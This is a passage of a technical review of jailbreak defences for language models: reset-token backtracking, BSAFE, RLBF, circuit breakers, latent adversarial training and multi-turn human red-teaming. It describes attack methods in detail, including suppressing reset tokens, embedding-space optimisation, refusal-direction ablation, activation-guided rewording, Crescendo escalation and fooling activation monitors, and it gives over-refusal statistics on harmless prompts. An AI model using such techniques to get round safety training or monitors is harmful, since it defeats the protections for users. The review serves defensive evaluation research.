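The team measured violation rates on 1,033 prompts from four test sets. With backtracking, Llama's rate was 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a version that had both training stages on the same data without resets. Gemma's was 6.1%, compared with 10.8%. The paper's abstract gives the Llama baseline as 6.1%, which doesn't match its results table. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and scored these responses, so any type of violation it misses could affect both.

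### An attack that suppresses the reset

The attacker has the weights but can't insert or suppress the reset token directly, and so looks for a suffix *s* that makes a harmful text *t* likely and a reset unlikely at every position in it:

$$-\log \pi(t \mid x, s) + \sum_i \max\big(0,\; c + \log \pi(\text{RESET} \mid x, s, t_{<i})\big)$$

The penalty at a position is zero once the probability of a reset there falls below $e^{-c}$, so the optimiser can focus on the harmful text. The model may still write *t*, continue for a sentence and then reset. When that happens, the attack extends *t* to cover everything before the reset and resumes the search. The attack uses GCG as its optimiser and runs for up to an hour on one H100 processor per request, about four times GCG's usual compute.

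The next table gives results after both training stages. The reset rate is the share of the backtracking model's responses that contain a reset.

| Model (release year) | Attack | ASR, baseline | ASR, backtracking | Reset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (2024) | Prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B (2024) | AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B (2024) | GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
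| Gemma-2-2B (2024) | Adaptive | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | Prefill | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

GCG and AutoDAN each ran on 200 requests. The paper doesn't say how many requests the adaptive attack used, but that attack's rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 requests. If so, the gap between GCG and the adaptive attack on Llama is nine requests.

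Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reset is hard to optimise away because the model can emit it after any token. The reset rates suggest that avoiding the reset was not the attack's only difficulty. On Llama, the adaptive attack left 63.5% of responses without a reset, but only 21.0% of responses were harmful. So in at least 42.5% of cases it avoided the reset without producing harmful text, although it succeeded 73.0% of the time on the baseline. The two parts of its objective, a fixed target and a penalty on the reset token, may conflict, or the search may have needed more time. An objective that scored only the text the user receives, like the whole-response reward of Geisler and colleagues, would need neither part.

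AutoDAN outperformed the adaptive attack on both models, even though it does not account for resets. Tramèr and colleagues treat this kind of result as a warning about the adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues found the result surprising and suggest that AutoDAN's long prompts are unlike anything the model saw in training.

Models trained with only the supervised stage had almost no protection against optimised prompts. The adaptive attack succeeded on 74.0% of requests for Llama and 80.0% for Gemma, and the models reset only 1.5% of the time.

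### Harmful text after a reset

The AutoDAN results contradict the adaptive attack's assumption that whatever follows a reset is safe. Llama reset in 84.5% of responses, but 37.0% of responses were harmful. Even if all of the 15.5% without a reset were harmful, at least 21.5% of requests must have produced a harmful answer after a reset, which is more than half of AutoDAN's successes on this model. The same calculation gives minimums of 4.3% for prefilling on Gemma and 1.5% for prefilling on Llama.

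An attacker could deliberately aim for this by letting the model discard its first attempt and optimising for what comes next. The paper doesn't test such an attack, but it mentions a simple fix in which the provider returns a standard refusal whenever the reset token appears. This would have limited AutoDAN's success rate to 15.5% on Llama, and it would rarely affect ordinary users because resets are rare in harmless conversations. On Gemma it might not have helped at all, because 76.5% of the responses contained no reset.

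### Repairing a passage instead of restarting

With BSAFE, the method of Sel and colleagues, the model repairs a passage in three steps:

1. It emits a backtrack token when it has written something harmful.
2. It copies out the harmful passage, which identifies what to remove.
3. It emits a replace token, writes a safe substitute and continues the answer.

This can happen several times in one response. Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so a provider can make the model stricter about racist language, for example, and more lenient about medical information. The team also used the tokens to limit what later fine-tuning could change. For training data, they used Gemma 2 27B to generate 128,000 question-and-answer pairs in which an ordinary answer turns harmful partway through, along with a safe replacement for each harmful passage.

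The team tested two kinds of prefill. The first set used 300 requests from Harmful HEx-PHI, with prefilled responses that were harmful from the start. The second used 100 of the team's own examples, in which the response began helpfully and then turned toxic. The table compares the ordinary instruction-tuned models with the BSAFE versions.

| Model (release year) | Harm at start, ordinary | Harm at start, BSAFE | Harm in middle, ordinary | Harm in middle, BSAFE |
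|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (2024) | 63.7% | 5.0% | 58% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 61.0% | 5.7% | 52% | 9% |
| Llama 3 1B (2024) | 77.0% | 6.3% | 69% | 7% |
| Llama 3 3B (2024) | 71.3% | 6.0% | 66% | 7% |

On the middle test, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to reset failed 45% of the time, hardly better than the ordinary model. The comparison favours BSAFE, since the test examples follow the same pattern as its training data. It is also unclear which method the 45% figure refers to, because the paper calls the baseline "Reset" but at one point credits it to Qi and colleagues, whose prefix-recovery models had no reset token. Sel and colleagues did not run an optimisation attack on BSAFE or try to suppress its tokens.

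*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, written by much of the same team, reported less favorable results for BSAFE. On harmful queries from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, BSAFE had an ASR of 17% to 22% without any attack, compared with 24% to 28% for ordinary models. BSAFE's training data also lowered the quality of answers, and a model trained on it won only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard instruction-tuned model.

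In the new method, RLBF, the model no longer copies out the passage, and the training examples are good answers the model wrote itself, with harmful passages inserted. Reinforcement learning then rewards safe answers and successful repairs, and penalises missed violations, failed repairs and unnecessary backtracking. This reduced the ASR on LMSYS to 1% or 2%. When the attacker placed harmful text mid-response, the ASR was 3% to 7%, about the same as after training on the new examples alone.

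The team also ran the adaptive attack of Zhang and colleagues on RLBF. The ASR was 4.7% on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI, the same as under plain GCG, so the attack may be a poor fit for the defence. The baselines are doubtful too. The paper doesn't say which model these tests used, and its other experiments use Gemma 2 and Llama 3. But its four figures for the undefended model (two for GCG and two for unusual decoding settings) are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If the baselines come from that earlier paper, the drop from 65.6% to 4.7% on AdvBench compares two different models.

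### Who controls the token

When the RLBF team blocked all backtracking tokens, its model's attack success rate on LMSYS rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the ordinary model, so about three quarters of the improvement had depended on the tokens. Blocking them only in the middle of the response raised the rate to 7%.

Zhang and colleagues found that their Llama model depended less on resetting. Their strongest setting divided the odds of a reset by nearly 500 million but only doubled the violation rate. If the rate started at 1.5%, it would still have been below the baseline's 5.2%. But both experiments used plain harmful requests. Losing the reset signal would probably matter much more against a prefill, where Llama reset 98.9% of the time.

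A company that serves the model can prevent users from blocking the backtracking token, but anyone who downloads the weights can block it. They may not need to, because the raw output still contains the text that the provider's software would have deleted. With BSAFE, it contains the harmful passage twice. How much an attacker gains this way depends on how much the model writes before it backtracks. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone with the weights could remove the safety training by fine-tuning.

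An API user can see deleted text too if the service displays tokens as the model produces them. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* proposes a small buffer, which must be at least as long as the deleted passage to hide it. The model can reset at any point, so to be certain, a provider would have to hold back the whole response until it is finished.

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to emit a warning token during a harmful answer and otherwise continue as before, leaving the provider to filter the result. They don't consider the method applicable to attackers who have the weights, because those attackers can use a harmful answer whether or not it is flagged. Their software checks the token's probability at each step rather than waiting for the model to select it, so random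 sampling can't skip the warning. A provider could monitor the reset token in the same way.

Because responses are sampled randomly, a user who repeats a prompt may get an unsafe response even if the first one was safe. Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which means drawing each token according to the model's probabilities. With one response per prompt, the backtracking models' violation rates were 2.8% for Llama and 7.6% for Gemma. With ten, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose to 16% and 39%. The baselines reached 66% and more than 80%, so backtracking still helped a lot. If the ten attempts had been independent and every prompt equally risky, the backtracking models' rates would have been about 25% and 55%, so the failures were probably concentrated on certain prompts.

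Even so, 39% is a high success rate for an attacker who only repeats a request, without a prefill or an optimiser. The team describes backtracking models as asymptotically safer under repeated sampling, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. A provider can limit attempts or suspend an account, but those measures don't apply to someone running the model at home, who can keep trying indefinitely.

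### Tests by other teams

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, used backtracking as a baseline for a rival method of their own, which trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning. They applied backtracking to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which reasons in writing before it answers. Backtracking brought some gains against jailbreak prompts, but the model did worse on StrongREJECT requests with prefilled reasoning and refused more harmless requests. Two of the researchers, Eric Smith and Jianfeng Chi, had also worked on the original backtracking paper. Because the team tested a different kind of model, their results are not a replication of the original numbers.

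The only other outside test is the "Reset" comparison by Sel and colleagues, who were also proposing a rival method and may have tested a different one. Only members of BSAFE's own team have re-tested it. No group without a competing method or a shared author appears to have published a test of either the reset token or BSAFE, so their robustness remains self-reported. For the reset token, the designers' own AutoDAN results, 37% on Llama and 60% on Gemma, are a better guide to what an attacker can achieve than the 21% and 27.5% from the adaptive attack.

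## Attacks on circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training retrain a model so that its activations respond differently to harmful content. Unlike backtracking, neither method depends on a special token that an attacker may be able to block, so an attacker must either find an input that still produces harmful text or tamper with the activations directly. The best-known outside test of circuit breakers fed the model optimised vectors in place of words and overturned one of the method's most striking original results.

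### The circuit-breaker loss

Zou and colleagues train on two collections of text, one of harmful responses and one of ordinary conversations. A frozen copy of the original model reads each text alongside the model in training, and the loss compares their activations. Let $z_0(x)$ be the original model's activations on text *x* and $z_\theta(x)$ those of the model in training. For a harmful text $x_s$ and an ordinary text $x_r$, the loss at training step *t* is

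$$c_s(t)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{z_0(x_s)\cdot z_\theta(x_s)}{\lVert z_0(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert z_\theta(x_s)\rVert}\right) + c_r(t)\,\lVert z_0(x_r) - z_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The first term reroutes the activations for harmful text. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training lowers the cosine to 0, where the maximum with zero switches the term off so that the activations aren't pushed further towards the opposite direction. The second term is the distance between the old and new activations on ordinary text, and minimising it preserves the model's normal behaviour.

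Over *T* training steps, the weight $c_s$ falls from α to α/2 while $c_r$ rises from 0 to α/2, so rerouting dominates at first and the two terms end up equally weighted. The whole procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU.

The rerouting term doesn't train the model to refuse. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a new vector can be at right angles to the original in many ways, and the loss is the same for all of them. The model may therefore switch to incoherent text. When the team measured refusals, it looked for improbable text as well as refusal phrases.

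The method also takes effect earlier than prefix-recovery training. In one example with a prefilled harmful response, the trained Llama-3 model's activations from layer 10 upwards had already diverged from their original direction while the model was still processing the prefill.

The training has to cover the harmful outputs, though it doesn't have to anticipate the attack. Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, and each model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category carried over to the others better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

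The original ASRs were low across many kinds of attack. The steering attack adds a vector to the model's activations to discourage refusal.

| Attack | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 (2023), original | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024), original | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP (transferred prompts) | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
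| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Activation steering | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Embedding-space | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

### Gradient descent on input vectors

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector before doing anything else. GCG has to choose from the fixed list of vectors that belong to real tokens, which is why it needs its slow search over token swaps. An embedding-space attack drops that restriction. It leaves the vectors of the request, *E(x)*, unchanged, adds a block of free vectors *A*, and repeatedly adjusts them:

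$$A \leftarrow A - \eta\,\nabla_A\big[-\log \pi(y^{*} \mid E(x), A)\big]$$

Here *y\** is the same kind of compliant opening that GCG uses, and η is the step size. This attack can follow the gradient in small steps, so the optimisation is far easier than GCG's. An attacker can't type the resulting vectors into a chat window, so they need control of the software that runs the model.

Zou and colleagues called this threat model unrealistically strong, but they also presented attacks on embeddings and activations as proxies for the worst case. Every text suffix corresponds to a sequence of embedding vectors, so the best embedding-space attack must do at least as well as the best suffix of the same length. If the 9.6% success rate had been close to the true maximum for embedding-space attacks, no suffix of that length could have done much better.

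The original table hinted that the figure was too low. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests and the embedding-space attack on only 15.7%. The comparison isn't exact, because PAIR rewrites the whole prompt while the embedding-space attack adds to a fixed request. Still, an attacker who can choose any vectors should rarely do worse than one who has to write readable English. Athalye and colleagues had listed this kind of reversal among the signs of a stuck optimiser.

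### Schwinn and Geisler's re-test

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding-space test on both released models, using the original code and the same HarmBench judge. They changed three things:

- **The optimiser.** The original attack was very sensitive to its step size. The new one used only the sign of each component of the gradient, so that large and small gradients produced equal steps.
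- **The starting point.** The original attack started from meaningless filler, and the models tended to write the target opening and then more filler. The new attack started from a meaningful instruction.
- **The responses checked.** The new attack generated and judged responses at intervals during the optimisation, 20 for each request, and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

| Version of the attack | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 (2023) with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) with circuit breakers |
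|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 responses checked | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the original figures because the first two changes require nothing extra from the attacker. Without any tuning, they more than tripled the ASR on Mistral and increased it fivefold on Llama-3.

The last row instead measures the chance that at least one of 20 responses is harmful. This is reasonable for an attacker who runs the model at home and can read all 20, but it also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake on each request. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of responses by hand and found one false positive, on a request that had also produced several harmful responses. Among 20 responses that the judge had labeled safe, they found three that were harmful. A few individual successes may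 be wrong, but judging errors can't plausibly explain the jump to 100%.

Checking many responses probably helped for the same reason that rewarding whole responses helps GCG. A circuit-breaker model can write the opening of a response and then become incoherent, and checking complete responses lets the attacker keep one that stays coherent.

The re-evaluation was independent and proposed no rival defence, although Schwinn had co-developed a method for embedding-space adversarial training the same year. Zou and colleagues supplied their code and models and helped with the test.

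### What the 100% result refutes

The new attack also had a 100% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Mistral-7B-v0.1, three 2023 models without circuit breakers. Because every model failed on every request, the result doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than ordinary safety training or that they add nothing. The number of steps needed to break each model might have shown whether circuit breakers at least made the attack harder.

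The result refutes the claim of robustness to unconstrained continuous attacks. It also removes the reassurance about text attacks, since a maximum success rate of 100% in embedding space puts no useful limit on how often they could succeed, though it doesn't show that any of them do.

Schwinn and Geisler agree that the threat model is unrealistic for a proprietary system and mainly relevant to open-weight models. Even there, someone with the weights could more easily fine-tune the safety training away. They recommend the attack mostly as a sanity check.

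Image attacks fall between text and embedding attacks because users of many commercial models can upload pictures, and pixel values are nearly continuous. Zou and colleagues (2024) attacked a circuit-breaker version of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that reads both images and text, by making limited changes to the images. The circuit-breaker version complied with 14.3% of 133 harmful requests, compared with 91.0% for the original model. Schwinn and Geisler didn't repeat this test or the activation-steering test, which used a fixed steering strength for each model and didn't optimise its vectors against the defence. Since the low embedding-attack rate didn't hold up when they retested it, neither of these low rates deserves much weight until someone has tried stronger attacks.

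### Resistance to text attacks

General-purpose text attacks also did poorly against circuit breakers when other teams ran them. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, tested a circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B (2024) with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The ASR was 3–7% for GCG and 9–17% for BEAST. The GCG figures are close to the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues reported. The rival defence performed about as well as circuit breakers on this model.

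*JULI* (2025) proposes an attack, so showing that circuit breakers fail would support its case. Most of the attacks it compared still failed against models with circuit breakers. On AdvBench, GCG scored 0.48 for harmful information, the new attack 2.35, and Emulated Disalignment 3.36. Emulated Disalignment needs a version of the model from before safety training. *JULI* describes this requirement as often impractical, but the base model for Llama-3-8B is public.

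The attacks that succeeded had better objectives. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, posted days after the code and models were released in 2024, the research group Confirm Labs pointed out that the original attacks all tried to force a similar compliant opening. The group bypassed the defence by targeting an opening that went straight into the content of an answer, and described the model as moderately vulnerable to such changes.

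Commenters on the post questioned how much this showed, because the group had chosen the target on a single request and reported success on that same request. One commenter argued that a defence should be measured by how much extra work it causes attackers, and that circuit breakers would be doing very well against GCG if attackers needed four times as many runs, each with a handwritten target. The testers replied that they had found a suitable target easily, on their fourth try, and that a robustness claim has to hold in the worst case. A single success proves that the weakness exists but doesn't show how common it is.

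The whole-response and reinforcement-learning attacks described earlier are better evidence that attacks with a different objective can beat the defence on many requests. So the original results still describe how the defence performs against standard text attacks with their standard objective, but they don't cover multi-turn conversations or attackers who change the objective.

A commenter also linked to an early public claim that someone had taken three hours to jailbreak Cygnet, the more heavily protected model from the same paper. This is an anecdote without a success rate.

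### Using activations to guide a text attack

An attacker who has a model's weights can read its activations and use them to choose the words of a prompt. The finished prompt is ordinary text, so it works wherever the same model runs, including behind an interface that doesn't show activations.

Confirm Labs used an objective based on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The attacker makes a more toxic copy of a model, then searches for a prompt that makes the defended model's activations resemble the copy's. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* rates the defence as highly vulnerable to this attack, even when the prompt also has to read fluently. This objective works better against circuit breakers than one that targets a fixed opening, because it targets the internal state that accompanies harmful output, which the defence tries to make unreachable.

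*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) rewords the request instead. The attack replaces words with near-synonyms and keeps a replacement if it moves the prompt's activations closer to the average for harmless requests. A second language model checks that the request still means the same thing, and another judges the response after each round. The team tested the attack on both circuit-breaker models with 159 HarmBench requests and reports that it bypasses the defence. The prompts stay short and natural, so filters that look for improbable text have trouble catching them. The check on meaning may be a weakness, because a series of small substitutions could turn a harmful request into a milder one that the model has less reason to refuse.

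Zou and colleagues had also tried monitoring activations without changing them. A small neural network read the activations at every token and stopped the response if it detected harm. Over five tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024), this reduced the average ASR from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attacker in those tests didn't know about the monitor. *Obfuscated Activations* (ICLR 2026) shows that attackers who optimise against defences of this kind can often get harmful output while making the activations look harmless to the defence.

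### Refusals of harmless prompts

A model can lower its ASR by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Zou and colleagues checked for this with 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral, compared with 20.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024).

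*Breaking Circuit Breakers* found a much bigger change on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts written to sound suspicious, where Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%.

When a reader asked about the discrepancy, the testers ran both sets themselves. On 200 WildChat requests, ordinary Llama-3 refused 5.5%, Llama-3 with circuit breakers refused 9% and Claude 3 Opus refused 20%, much like the original figures. On OR-Bench, Claude 3 Opus refused only 9%. The two sets evidently measure different things. Many of the WildChat refusals had nothing to do with danger, such as when Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters. The results may also differ because the ordinary text in circuit-breaker training included XSTest, a set similar to OR-Bench. Having been trained on one such set, the model may not have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in general.

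The testers suspected that the model had started responding more to alarming words and less to what the user wanted. They could provoke a refusal by adding a phrase about obeying the law to an innocent question. Another commenter doubted that this fully explained the model's behaviour, since it also detected harmful requests written in French or in euphemisms. Someone else saw nothing wrong with refusing requests that look suspicious.

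A provider might well accept that tradeoff, but it affects how to read the ASRs. Some of the improvement presumably came from refusing a wider range of requests, which a refusal-trained model could also do without any change to its activations. To separate this effect from that of changing the activations, a test would have to compare circuit breakers with an ordinary model trained to refuse the same 38.5% of OR-Bench. Despite their criticisms, the testers called the method a major step forward.

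### The objective of latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training sets two optimisers against each other. The inner one looks for a change δ to the activations that makes the model misbehave, and the outer one trains the model to behave well despite it. In its basic form, for a request *x* and a desired response *y*, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)\Big]$$

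The bound ε limits the length of the change. Without it, the inner optimiser could replace the activations with nonsense that has no sensible response, and the model would learn nothing useful.

This version is untargeted, because the inner optimiser only tries to make the desired response unlikely. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a specific goal. For each request they have a refusal *r* and a harmful response *h*, and the inner optimiser minimises

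$$-\log \pi_\theta(h \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The same expression, with *h* and *r* swapped, is then used to train the model to refuse and avoid the harmful response while its activations are changed. For the Llama-3 model, another term penalises drift from the original model's predictions on harmless conversations, and this term is computed with the activations unchanged.

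The team changed activations only at the positions of the request's tokens, at four layers spread through the network. Each layer had its own bound on the size of the change, which the team chose by experiment. The bound is a sphere, so it allows changes of the same length in every direction. Activations naturally vary far more in some directions than in others, so a change of a given length might be routine in one direction and extreme in another. When training models to forget facts about Harry Potter, the team tried a bound shaped to fit this variation. This weakened the forgetting but did less harm to general ability.

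The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) show how much of the improvement came from refusal training alone. AutoPrompt is an older gradient search over tokens. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and adds a GCG search.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefill | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
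| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training accounted for most of the reduction in attack success for every attack except PAIR, which it made slightly more successful. The last column doesn't isolate the effect of latent adversarial training, because the full combination also includes embedding training. The targeted version did much better than the untargeted one against prefill and GCG attacks.

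These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Under HarmBench's classifier, the attack success rate against the original Llama-3 was 59.6% for GCG and 72.9% for prefilling. The choice of judge could therefore explain about two thirds of the gap between this paper's prefilling baseline and the one in the circuit-breaker paper.

### Outside the perturbation bound

The inner optimiser approximates the worst case only for changes to the activations that are limited in size and made at the chosen layers and positions. The model gets no comparable training on larger changes or changes elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the attacker. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), which developed the untargeted version, states that its threat model does not include attackers with access to the activations. The method changes activations during training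 in the hope that a model that withstands these changes will also withstand unfamiliar prompts.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested the device itself. They weren't proposing a defence. Using the published code, they applied the untargeted method to Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) at one early layer, and trained a second copy with changes to its embeddings. They then attacked the models by removing the refusal direction. Earlier research had found that much of a chat model's tendency to refuse lies along a single direction in its activations, which a researcher can estimate by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. If $\hat r$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the attack replaces every activation *z* with

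$$z' = z - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} z)$$

This removes the whole component along $\hat r$, whatever its size, at every layer and position, whereas training had covered only limited changes at a single layer.

After the attack, the model with ordinary safety training refused 20.4% of 520 harmful requests, the one with latent training refused 16.9%, and the one with embedding training refused 38.1%. The safer reading is that latent training gave no protection against this attack, while embedding training gave some. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training made the model more vulnerable than ordinary safety training had, but those two models differed by only 18 requests, and the confidence intervals overlap.

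The team also swapped directions between models. The latently trained model held up better when the direction came from one of the other models, but its own direction was the most damaging, whichever model it was used on. The reason seems to be that latent training made the signal for refusal cleaner, and so easier to find and remove, although the team had expected it to scatter the signal. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how the latently trained model's activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the ordinary model and 49% after embedding training.

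These results don't apply directly to Sheshadri and colleagues' models, which were trained with targeted changes at four layers and with embedding training, the only component that helped in these tests. The results also don't show that a prompt could have the same effect. The successor method in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) addresses the attack by removing the refusal feature during training so that the model learns to stay safe without it.

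An attacker can also escape the bound by changing the model's weights. In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues made Zephyr-7B (2023) forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then tried to restore it by training repeatedly on two examples. This retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the team had used standard forgetting methods, and still closed 59.9% when it had added latent adversarial training.

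## Multi-turn attacks on single-turn safety training

Most of the attacks described so far use a single request and response. A multi-turn attack spreads a harmful goal over a conversation, so no single message has to state it. The attacker needs only a chat window, not access to weights or output probabilities, or the ability to prefill responses. In 2024, multi-turn attacks by human testers got past circuit breakers on about half of test requests and latent adversarial training on three quarters, while a set of standard automated attacks had succeeded on 10% or less. The testers were also more flexible than the automated attacks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone.

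### States that single-turn training leaves out

In Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn attack, which dates from 2024, the attacker starts with harmless questions about a subject and then asks for a little more each time, often about something in the model's last answer. The final request can be short and look harmless by itself, because the earlier conversation supplies the context that makes it harmful.

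Just before its reply at turn *t*, the model has received

$$h_t = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where each *u* is a user message and each *a* is one of the model's own replies. Prefix-recovery training covers a much simpler state, made up of one openly harmful request and the first tokens of an openly harmful answer. In a Crescendo conversation, the latest message may not look harmful, and the reply may go only slightly further than the one before.

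A prefill attack puts the attacker's text inside the current response, past the point where the model would normally refuse. In a multi-turn attack, the harmful context is in earlier turns. Each reply starts after a new assistant header, where safety training is strongest, so the model can refuse at every turn. The attack succeeds because the latest message gives the model no obvious reason to refuse. The model also wrote the earlier replies, so they match its style, and its safety training didn't stop it from writing them.

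Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prove that a low training loss on single requests can't by itself limit the risk in a conversation. Two models can have identical losses on the training examples while one is safe at every turn and the other unsafe at every turn. The team also works out when single-turn training would carry over. Let *B* be the total probability that the original model gives to unsafe next tokens, summed over the states that the trained model reaches in a conversation. Under some assumptions, the expected number of unsafe replies is at most

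$$\big[1-\rho\,(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\big]\,B + L$$

Here ρ is the share of that risk in states that match a training example with the same harmful intent. Training cut the unsafe probability at those examples by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. The slack ε allows for differences between an example and the matching conversation, and *L* is any risk that training added elsewhere.

As an invented example, suppose that training cuts the unsafe probability twentyfold (Δ ≈ 3), that matching states account for half the risk, and that *L* is zero. With ε = 0.5, the bound is about 43% below *B*. With ε = 1.5, it is no lower than *B*, and only a larger cut on the training examples would lower it. The theorem doesn't give the size of ε for a real model.

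### Human testers against four defences

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), most of them at the data company Scale AI, used experienced red-teamers (people who look for failures in AI systems) for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The great majority of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. They could choose among three temperature settings but could not prefill a response or edit the model's earlier replies.

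The testers attacked four versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024), each with a different defense: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, DeRTa, or Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with other controls. DeRTa, introduced in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), trains a model to give a safe response after a harmful opening of random length. It also trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position in a complete harmful response.

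DeRTa's designers reported that it cut the average attack success rate against Llama-3-70B (2024) over six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8%. Most of this came from training the model to switch to a refusal at every position in a harmful response. Over the four black-box attacks, that component alone lowered the average from 63.6% to 17.6%, while training on refusals that follow harmful openings lowered it only to 55.8%. They also prefilled the model's response with a refusal that turned into an offer to help, and the model stayed safe on every request. They trained only on single-turn data and expected the method to extend naturally to conversations, but they hadn't tested this.

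Scale AI's testers worked on 240 HarmBench requests. One tester had up to 30 minutes for each request, and if the result was only a partial success, a second tester started from scratch. A reviewer checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester could try, and a second reviewer checked that attempt. GPT-4o then checked the jailbreaks that people had accepted and rejected about 6% to 12% of them. It could remove successes but not add them, so the success rates for human attacks are probably conservative.

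The table compares the human results with those of six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, run with HarmBench's default settings. The "any of six" column counts a request if at least one of the six attacks succeeded on it.

| Defence | Human, multi-turn | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
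| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.5 minutes |

Cygnet's automated results come from Zou and colleagues' paper, and the later team warns against comparing them directly with its own. The later paper's abstract reports human success rates above 70%, but the rate against circuit breakers was lower. The automated attacks together had already succeeded against DeRTa on more than two thirds of requests, so its weakness can't be due mainly to multi-turn conversation.

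The study doesn't show how much protection each defence gave, because the testers didn't attack ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct under the same conditions. One tester who knew the ordinary model found the version with latent adversarial training only slightly harder to break. The ranking of the defences is also uncertain, because the testers' comments suggest that they attacked circuit breakers first and so may have had more practice by the time they reached the others.

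Several testers thought that the circuit-breaker model reacted to particular words, as Confirm Labs had suspected. A single gibberish reply also spoiled the rest of the conversation, so testers had to go back or start again. This slowed them down and made them more careful, but it would also disrupt an innocent conversation that included one of those words.

### Activations during a Crescendo conversation

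*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) with those of its circuit-breaker version. The researchers work at Microsoft, and two of them had helped invent Crescendo.

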